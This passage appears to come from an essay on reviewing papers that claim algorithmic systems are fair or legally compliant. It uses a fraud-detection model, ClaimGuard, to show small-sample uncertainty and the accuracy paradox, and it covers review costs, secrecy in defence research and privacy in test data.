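The overall flag rates are equal, as the abstract says, but among people with no recorded fraud, those born abroad are about twice as likely to face an investigation. With only ten such people, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.9 to 4.2, which is too wide to establish whether the groups are investigated at equal rates. Narrowing the margin to roughly 25% either way would require about 11 times as many claims.

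ClaimGuard finds 30 of the 60 frauds and wrongly flags 30 other claims, so it classifies 1,940 of the 2,000 claims correctly, an accuracy of 97%. A program that never flagged anyone would have the same accuracy. ClaimGuard is still better at finding fraud than random selection, since 60 claims picked at random would include only about two frauds. The reviewer asks the authors to report the comparison with random selection instead of accuracy, and to add one with the city's current way of choosing claims.

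Finally, the reviewer suggests wording that the evidence permits:

> We tested the model on 2,000 past claims from one city. It flagged 3% of claimants born abroad and 3% of others. Among claims without recorded fraud, it flagged 2.5% of those from claimants born abroad and 1.3% of those from others, a difference that may be due to chance. Some households were in both the training and test data. We did not assess compliance with discrimination law.

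### Time, secrecy and privacy

A review like this takes time, and most reviewers are unpaid. Journals could reserve it for papers that claim compliance, which editors can usually identify from the abstract. Authors who don't want the scrutiny could remove the claim and publish the same results. The privacy standard gives authors a similar choice. Some of the work needs a specialist. The reviewer of ClaimGuard had to know a court case about car loans, so a journal may need to pay a lawyer for an hour instead of expecting a computer scientist to find the case.

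Defence researchers may have good reasons to keep test results secret. If they publish that a detector fails in fog, an enemy can wait for fog. Reviewers with security clearance can examine such results, but the public then has to trust the reviewers. Researchers can partly solve this by publishing the number of test cases and how they chose them. Any statistician who was told that the NSA had only seven known couriers would have seen that SKYNET's test was weak, and publishing that number would not have identified anyone. If even these details have to stay secret, the researchers can still use the evidence to advise a commander, but they should leave the compliance claim out of the public paper.

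Test data can contain sensitive information such as medical records. An independent body can run a developer's program inside the hospital that holds the records and release only the scores, so nobody has to copy the data. But repeated scores can reveal who is in a data set, as Ganev and De Cristofaro showed by attacking similarity tests. Limiting the number of runs reduces this risk and prevents developers from tuning a model to the test.

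Small groups are the hardest to handle. Supporting a claim of equal treatment requires separate results for them, but if a hospital reports that its model missed the only patient from a particular country, readers may be able to work out who the patient is. The hospital could give the detailed results to a regulator and publish results for broader categories, but it could not cite them as evidence that the smallest groups fare equally.
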